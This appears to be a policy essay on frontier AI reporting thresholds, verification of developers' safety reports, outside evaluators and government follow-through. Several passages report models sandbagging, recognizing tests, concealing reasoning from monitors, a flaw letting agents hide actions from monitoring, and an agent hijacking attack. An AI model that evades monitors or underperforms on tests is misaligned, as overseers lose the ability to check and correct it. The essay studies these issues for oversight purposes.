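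Few models seem to have crossed the 10^26 threshold since. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. It put only two above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it had no figure for several others. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a legal note on a state law of July 2026, also counts only a handful of models above 10^26.

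Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. These figures include only notable, publicly known models, and they count versions built on the same initial training as one model.

These counts are rough, because many developers do not publish their training computation. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so the model could be above or below the reporting threshold. In its main database, Epoch AI treats its best estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30.

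Outsiders can therefore disagree about whether a law applies to anyone. Brookings states in its explanation of SB 53 that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 does. Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. This is hard to reconcile with its first claim, since SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained such a model or started to.

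### The criteria in later laws and bills

Lawmakers have since combined computation with other criteria or replaced it. California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of California's requirements apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Illinois applies its heaviest duties only to companies above the same revenue figure, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. New York first adopted tests based on the cost of computation, but Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports an agreement to replace them with the $500 million test. In Congress, H.R. 9917 would use training cost and the revenue from a particular system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

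| Measure | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | None |
| BIS proposal (2024) | A training run over 10^26 operations | None |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | None |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26, including later training | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26, plus smaller models trained from such a model | Over $500 million in revenue |
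| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties |
| June 2026 order | No computation figure; the director of the National Security Agency decides | None |
| H.R. 9917 (bill) | Over $100 million in training cost | At least $500 million from the system in the prior year, if offered to others |

California's SB 53 lists factors that are useful for comparing these criteria. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify that determination.

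### Computation

A developer can use a simple formula to calculate a training run's computation before the run starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a test based on computation spares everyone else the burden. The test also works for unreleased models, because the duty begins with training, not sale. However, outsiders have trouble verifying the figure.

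The more serious problem is that computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but did better at many tasks, including coding. New methods for teaching a model to reason after its initial training had made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of that initial training. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, so GPT-5 may not have reached the 10^26 reporting threshold.

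Like GPT-5, most of the best models released between early 2023 and September 2025 would not have triggered a report under the 2023 threshold, if Epoch AI's estimates are about right. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. It estimates GPT-4's at 2.1 × 10^25, so most used less than 6.3 × 10^25. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 scored 150.0, above Grok 4's 147.4, even though Grok 4 used about five times the threshold amount.

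This may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more computation than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods at a larger scale.

Developers have other ways to stay below the reporting threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model use more computation when it answers questions. It points out that none of the current thresholds counts computation used after training. A model can therefore become more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

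Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A small company could take a very large model that someone else had published, remove its safeguards, and have nothing to report under BIS's rule. SB 53 seems to leave the same gap, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of computation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Even that threshold would have missed most modifications that take little computation.

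A developer can also use a large model to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), New York's law as originally signed covered the smaller model if the computation cost more than $5 million. BIS had no such provision, and its definition of training covered the process by which a model learns, so the computation the larger model used to produce training examples probably would not have counted.

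### Revenue and training cost

Revenue is easier to check than computation, since companies keep accounts and many publish them. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the test by moving its research into a subsidiary. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no product would fall below the $500 million threshold however powerful its model was. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

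The revenue test in H.R. 9917 is even narrower, because it counts only the previous year's revenue from a system offered to others. A new model has none, and a developer might replace it before it ever qualified, unless officials treated successive versions as one system. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November. The test may not cover unreleased models at all. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill followed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI models, and that the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

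Training cost is closer to computation, but it falls as chips get cheaper, even when the amount of computation stays the same. A run of 10^26 operations on a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 29 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million, above the $100 million line in H.R. 9917. At $1, training the same model would cost about $69 million, below the line.

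More efficient training has a similar effect. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods let a developer match a model that cost about $200 million in initial training for about $20 million. A cost test that covers only the final training run also misses the experiments that made the run possible. Epoch AI thinks those experiments may have made GPT-5 more expensive to develop overall than GPT-4.5.

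### Measured capability

Choosing which models to ask about by testing what they can do most closely matches the reason for asking. Such a test would cover GPT-5 however much computation was used to train it, as well as a small model that had learned dangerous skills from a larger one. The June 2026 order takes this approach, using a classified benchmark.

Nobody can test a model before training it, so a capability test gives no early warning of a planned training run. If the benchmark is secret, developers cannot easily tell whether they must report. Officials cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer tells them about it and gives them access. The result can also depend on how much computation the model uses to answer, so a quick test might understate what a determined user could get from the model.

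A computation threshold still seems the best starting point for a reporting duty. It works before training begins, and a company that has to report a harmless model loses only a few hundred hours of staff time. A capability test could then add models below the threshold. Including a harmless model would be a much more serious mistake under licensing, where the model might have to wait for permission, so a threshold that is good enough for reporting may be too crude for deciding which models need a license.

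### Who can change the thresholds

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. BIS expected its updates to limit how many more companies had to report, which suggests a higher threshold. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of models. More efficient training is a reason to lower them, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same level of capability. A rising threshold continues to cover the largest new models but stops covering new models at older levels of capability, which may still be dangerous.

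Biden left these decisions to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to update the technical conditions regularly. California's legislators kept more control. To address opponents' concerns, they removed the state attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the Legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

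## Whether anyone can check a developer's report

Under the rule BIS proposed in 2024, a company would have chosen and run its own safety tests, then described the results in writing to officials who had no access to the model. BIS could have sent back an incomplete report, but it would have had trouble recognizing one, because only the company would have known which tests it had run.

### Four ways a report can mislead

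Suppose a company tests whether its new model helps amateurs make a biological weapon. The model is dangerous, but the company's report reassures officials. This could happen in four ways:

- a false statement, if the model gave real help and the company wrote that it did not
- an omission, if the company ran several tests and left out the worst result
- a weak test, if the company accurately reported a good score on a test that was too crude to reveal the danger
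- an undetected result, if the model had the ability but did not show it and nobody at the company noticed

Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to a federal agency about something material, so a company that invented a test result for BIS would have risked prosecution. Illinois's own ban on false statements takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The National Law Review, it covers material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its safety framework, the document describing how the company manages such risks.

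Omissions are harder to punish than false statements. If a company claims to have listed every test, leaving one out makes that claim false. Otherwise, a prosecutor has to show that the rest of the report was misleading or that the company had a duty to include the missing result. Much therefore depends on how the question is worded. BIS's word "relevant" would have given a company room to leave out an awkward test. A demand for every biological-weapons test run on a particular model would have left less room.

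Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains something close to an omission. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. The nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public sentence could easily have concluded that the company was well short of two, but a ban on false statements would probably not have covered the sentence, because it matched the central estimate.

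A ban on knowingly false statements doesn't cover a weak test or an undetected result, because the company believes what it writes. Anthropic has acknowledged both problems. In a research post quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, it wrote that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it". Scores can change when a tester switches from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, or just reorders the answer choices. A test that asks one question at a time can also miss a model that refuses at first but complies by the fifth message.

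Tests may miss more as models get better at recognizing them. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned its models may recognize tests more often than researchers believe. A model could then "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can. Anthropic listed this among the limitations in its own *Risk Report* (2026). That was candid, but an official who is told that a test score may be too low still has no way to tell by how much.

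### Models are becoming harder to monitor

The best recent evidence on undetected results comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. Developers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Often a second model monitors the agent by reading its actions and written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many of the properties this method depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In May, another AISI report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), had warned of such a decline, based partly on 25 interviews with experts.

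One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). When told to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, recent models did so better than older ones, but they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In a simulated setting, recent models also got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older models did, although the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps.

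These tests measured the models' ability to hide things that researchers had told them to hide, so the results do not show how often models hide things in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core method of oversight. But a developer's honest report that it read a model's reasoning and found nothing alarming is weaker evidence of safety if the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

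### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and could compare the public versions with unpublished material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developer did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

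Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have judged the overall risk roughly correctly but overrated one of the main safeguards. This matters because the next model may be capable enough that the safeguards are needed.

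METR had similar reservations about how Anthropic assessed another danger, that AI might speed up AI research until nobody could control it. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) did not think the company's February report adequately supported its conclusion. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

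These reviews are good evidence about Anthropic but poor evidence about the industry, because Anthropic volunteered for them and a company that refuses outside review may have more to hide. Still, they suggest that even a fairly open developer's public report can leave out things that would change an expert's view.

### Questions and whistleblowers

The cheapest check is to ask the company more questions. BIS would have done this at public expense and in confidence. METR has done it without legal power. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, the company answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tried to tell readers wherever this private evidence had affected its conclusions.

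A reviewer who asks good questions can find an omission or show that a test was too easy. But the company writes the answers as well as the report, and the reviewer has to know what to ask about. BIS would therefore have needed staff who knew how frontier developers test their models.

An employee may already know when a report misdescribes a test. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned and publicly criticized the company. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". Few people are better placed to notice a gap between a test and its description. But his main complaint was about safety culture, which he thought mattered more than particular rules. An official would have learned from it that something was wrong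 at OpenAI, but not necessarily which statements in its reports to doubt.

Whistleblowing costs the government almost nothing, and the company cannot edit what a whistleblower says. The employee takes the risk, so legal protection matters. Illinois will require large developers to provide anonymous internal reporting channels from 2028 and will forbid retaliation. California's SB 53 already protects some employees, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a colleague delete a bad result may have to rely on general employment law.

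Employees can expose lies and omissions in a developer's report, and sometimes a test that everyone inside the company knows is weak, but they cannot report a danger that nobody there has noticed.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, METR ran a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing further that was important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers distinguish a harmless redaction from one that conceals the main evidence.

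METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

The terms of access vary a good deal. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report on these terms. If it found the chapter badly misleading, Anthropic could keep that finding from the public. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their work and they can publicly dispute the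 redactions.

METR is in the highest tier. Since October 2026, six of its staff have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

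A separate METR project shows that inside access can make reviewers much better informed while everyone else still has to take someone's word. Four researchers spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using internal data and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. As Brinsa notes, METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

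OpenAI's first experiment was more secretive but produced a more concrete result. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A reporting requirement could not have made OpenAI disclose that flaw if the company did not know about it.

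OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary of it. The company could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but they had not checked this. Both nonprofits said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. So is the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump in September, which includes having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Anthropic has compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot remove them over an unfavorable report.

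### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor will check whether a company has complied with its safety framework. The public will get a redacted summary, while the state attorney general and the emergency management agency will get the full report. Developers will presumably pay, as companies do for audits of their accounts.

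Giving officials the full report improves on the voluntary arrangements, because a company can show the state its trade secrets without revealing them to competitors.

An auditor need only check whether the company followed a framework that the company itself wrote, and so can confirm that it ran every test it promised without assessing whether those tests were good. The auditor should catch many false statements and omissions about compliance, but will catch a weak test only if the framework promised a stronger one or the auditor does more than the minimum.

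California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and assigns government bodies to verify the companies' claims. In September 2026 the state also adopted laws on third-party auditors and independent verification organizations. The latter term usually means private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems against goals the government has set. In principle, state approval could keep out reviewers who are too friendly to companies or don't know enough, but it would do less to stop companies from choosing the most lenient of those approved. Two months later, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California still needed to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

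### Testing by government

An official who tests the model directly doesn't have to rely on the company's choice of tests or its account of the results. The UK does this through AISI, at public expense. The UK government says the institute tests leading models before and after release and works with developers to improve their safeguards. AISI publishes findings itself, though not always in full. For example, its December work on monitoring included a model code-named Derwent, whose developer it did not identify.

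Government testers can still run out of hard tests, because a test can be too weak within months of being written. AISI took five months to design, build and secure a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest cyberattack test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI said that the test "was solved the first time we used it" and that its findings were a lower bound on what the models could do. The simulated network had no human defenders and the models had their usual safeguards switched off, so the result does not show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

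Models that recognize when they are being tested are a problem for AISI as well as for developers. But AISI can compare models from several companies using the same methods, which a developer normally cannot do with its rivals' unreleased models.

The main arrangements differ most in who controls what the public sees:

| Check | Who pays | Who can redact | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's follow-up questions (proposed) | Government | Nothing to redact, as answers stay confidential | Nobody, unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defense |
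| METR's October 2026 review | METR's donors | Anthropic, which could also veto the review | METR |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, within narrow limits | METR |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | METR's donors, for its share | OpenAI, without the evaluators disclosing it | METR and Redwood, in summary only |
| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Presumably the developer | The public summary can have redactions; the state's copy is complete | A summary becomes public |
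| AISI's tests | UK government | AISI decides what to leave out of its own reports | AISI |

### Objections to outside checking

One practical objection is that too few people can do this work. METR appears in nearly every arrangement described above, and it could not put six people inside every frontier developer without growing a great deal. Supporters of compulsory audits can reply that a legal requirement creates steady demand, and that Illinois has given firms until 2028 to hire and train. Large consultancies have already started. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is working with Anthropic on evaluations and adversarial testing. But a shortage is likely to last longest for the most useful work, because far fewer people can tell that a model is concealing an ability than can learn to check whether a company followed its own procedures.

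Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. Without an equivalent of accounting standards, an auditor of AI safety may have only the company's own framework to apply.

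Cotra proposes spending less effort on verifying claims and more on producing and publishing evidence. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could help write standards, and everyone could judge whether an evaluator did good work. This seems right for now, and it is also a reason to require reports before anyone knows what the rules should be. But her approach depends on companies allowing publication, and about six weeks later Anthropic's redactions removed much of the evidence she wanted outsiders to see.

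Companies object that outsiders may leak their secrets. Evaluators who work at several developers could carry ideas between them, and hackers could attack an evaluator whose security is weaker than a large AI company's. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026 and probed METR's systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

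Developers can reduce this risk without refusing access. OpenAI accompanied the pilot evaluators on site and gave them devices that never left the premises, and Anthropic keeps its model designs off limits. Redaction is more contentious. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's heavy redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. He may be right, but his argument supports keeping the details from competitors, not from a government office that can protect them.

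Finally, auditors may go easy on the companies they depend on. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author of METR's study of Anthropic's research received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR disclosed the offer and has since changed its policy to require anyone in that position to withdraw. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR refuses money from these companies, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and its reviews of Anthropic have been critical enough to suggest that it is not simply trying to please the company.

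Evaluators still depend on developers for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and could choose others next year. Compulsory audits would help only partly if each developer could still pick and pay its own auditor. The government could avoid this problem by appointing the assessor itself and giving that person a legal right to enter the developer's premises. While the DPA is in force, section 705 already lets the President authorize inspections of a company's records and premises, but only for the Act's purposes.

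## What the government did with the reports and studies

A developer's report matters only if someone in government reads it and has a decision to make. Under the 2023 order, very little evidence became public that officials read the reports or had decisions to make with them.

### The January 2024 survey

BIS sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at the time that companies would have to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and share their safety results for review by officials. The White House announced three days later that it had used the DPA to compel these reports.

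BIS is not known to have named any company that received its questions. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are the obvious guesses. No company is known to have published the questions it received or its answers. Officials have not said how many companies replied or whether any reply described a dangerous result.

The DPA's confidentiality rule explains only part of this silence. The rule protects what each company submitted, but Commerce still published an assessment of the American chip industry in December 2023, based on the same kind of survey. No such assessment of AI developers is known to exist.

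The survey's only visible use was in preparing the rule for quarterly reports. When BIS proposed that rule in September 2024, it described the survey as a pilot. The answers may have helped BIS estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and may have led it to change the conditions for computing clusters, but BIS did not say so.

No known decision about a particular model, contract or investment relied on the survey. Officials may have used the answers in classified work, but supporters of the reporting duty cannot point to a danger it uncovered.

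The timing was also poor. Companies answering in early 2024 could describe their plans and their security, but they probably had no finished model above 10^26 operations to report on, since the first known one came a year later.

### What came of three other tasks

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department office that advises the president on communications policy, had 270 days to report on models with openly released weights. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot take it back. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received more than 300, and published its report that July.

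NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting these models nor ruled out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks, evaluate it against agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew. Officials had considered a rule and found they could not yet justify one, which was a reasonable outcome for a pre-regulatory study.

NTIA's monitoring plan needed specialist staff and a steady supply of information, but Trump revoked the 2023 order less than six months after the report came out. No monitoring program on the scale NTIA described is known to have started. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, mainly to compete with China, so the policy NTIA had recommended for the short term continued without the monitoring meant to accompany it.

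Commerce formally proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers and took comments until the end of April 2024. It is not known to have issued a final version. In May 2025 BIS instead warned companies that they might need an export license if they supplied computing power for training models that would serve Chinese military or weapons programs. A cloud provider that heeds the warning has to look out for suspicious customers but does not have to file routine reports.

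Biden had asked officials to work towards making the Department of Homeland Security's guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory, which makes them the most revealing case. The department published them on 29 April 2024. They advise operators of power grids, water systems and similar services on attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how those systems are designed or installed. That November, the department published another voluntary framework, which set out who should be responsible for what. The 240 days for coordinating mandatory steps ended on 25 December, less than a month before the revocation, and no mandatory rule is known to have followed.

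These three tasks produced useful documents but no new binding rule.

### How the BIS rule lapsed

BIS published its proposal for quarterly reports on 11 September 2024 and accepted comments until 11 October, half the 60 days recommended in the government's rulemaking chart. The presidential election was less than four weeks after the comment period closed. Republicans had promised in their July platform to repeal the 2023 order, so BIS knew the rule might not survive if Trump won.

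BIS had 101 days between the close of comments and the inauguration to finish the rule. That was feasible for a rule affecting at most 15 companies, and BIS did finish a far more ambitious one in January 2025, when it issued worldwide export controls on advanced chips. Those controls also required a license to send the weights of some closed models abroad, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the export controls and not enforce them.

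BIS finalized a licensing rule for exports while its reporting rule for domestic developers was still unfinished. The survey may have informed the export controls, but no public link between the two is known. After Trump revoked the order behind the reporting rule, BIS did not finish it, so there was no final rule to repeal.

### The testing center that survived

The most durable result of this period was the US AI Safety Institute, which the 2023 order did not mention. Biden's administration announced it two days after he signed the order. The institute was housed in NIST and took on much of NIST's work on testing models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results.

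These agreements were voluntary. In October 2024 Biden told the institute to seek voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. His officials could compel companies to hand over test results, but they asked permission to run their own tests.

The institute, which depended on NIST's general powers and the companies' consent, survived the order's revocation. Its first director left in February 2025. In June, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on national security and foreign competition. It has since published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a small part of the monitoring that NTIA wanted.

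CAISI's work also led to a change in a product. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could have impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

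CAISI found the flaws by attacking OpenAI's product, and OpenAI fixed them without being ordered to. The 2024 survey is not known to have achieved as much. OpenAI had not found the flaws itself, so it could not have disclosed them to officials in a written report.

### Whether officials learned enough to write better rules

The main argument for pre-regulatory steps is that officials need to understand a technology before they regulate it. A bad early rule might forbid something harmless or miss the real danger, and it can be hard to repeal. Filing a report is a small burden on a developer by comparison. Handling reports also gives an agency a reason to hire people who understand the subject, so it is ready if Congress later wants a binding rule.

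Some of this record supports the argument. BIS's proposal closed the order's loophole for clusters split between two sites. NTIA avoided recommending restrictions it could not justify. CAISI built a staff who could find flaws that a large developer had missed.

But the argument depends on officials still being there, and still being allowed to use what they have learned, when it is needed. Biden's reporting program lasted less than 15 months. The survey answers stayed confidential, so outside researchers could not continue the work, and a new administration had little reason to defend a program whose results the public had not seen. CAISI lasted longer partly because developers wanted to work with it and it could publish some of its findings.

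Learning also has no natural end, since officials can always commission another study. Companies that oppose a rule have a strong incentive to encourage them to do so.

The 2023 order set deadlines for dozens of documents but almost none for decisions based on them. This does not fully explain why the rules were missing in 2024, because the election cut the work short. On this evidence, officials build expertise better through hands-on access to models than by asking companies for written answers, but neither method reliably leads to a rule.

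### The June 2026 order

Trump's officials returned to reviewing models in 2026, after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. They drafted an order that would give the government an early look at such models. Trump called off the first signing, planned for May, because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

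The main change before the president signed the order on 2 June was to shorten the government's preview from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, called this a "minor win" for the tech industry in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought the order was otherwise much the same as earlier drafts, including parts that companies had complained about. The government would still decide which models the order covered.

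The text in the Federal Register sets out a process with four parts:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
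4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, so that defenders of important systems can use the model early.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. A developer that followed every step might therefore keep the public waiting more than a month, even though the government's preview had ended.

This order gives officials a clearer use for what they learn than the 2023 order did. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Officials who learn in advance that a model can break into a common type of software can start getting that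 software fixed.

The order is narrower in other respects. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that helped amateurs make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The order also sets no standard for a safe model and doesn't specify what should happen if officials and a developer disagree about whether a model is ready.

The order's bar on licensing is also narrow. It only prevents officials from reading the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory license. The order expressly preserves the powers they already have under other laws, and officials used one of those powers ten days later.

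### What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with foreign nationals. Officials worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards, according to the Bloomberg story *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all users, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals.

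Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The Reuters story *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, carried by CNA, quotes Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

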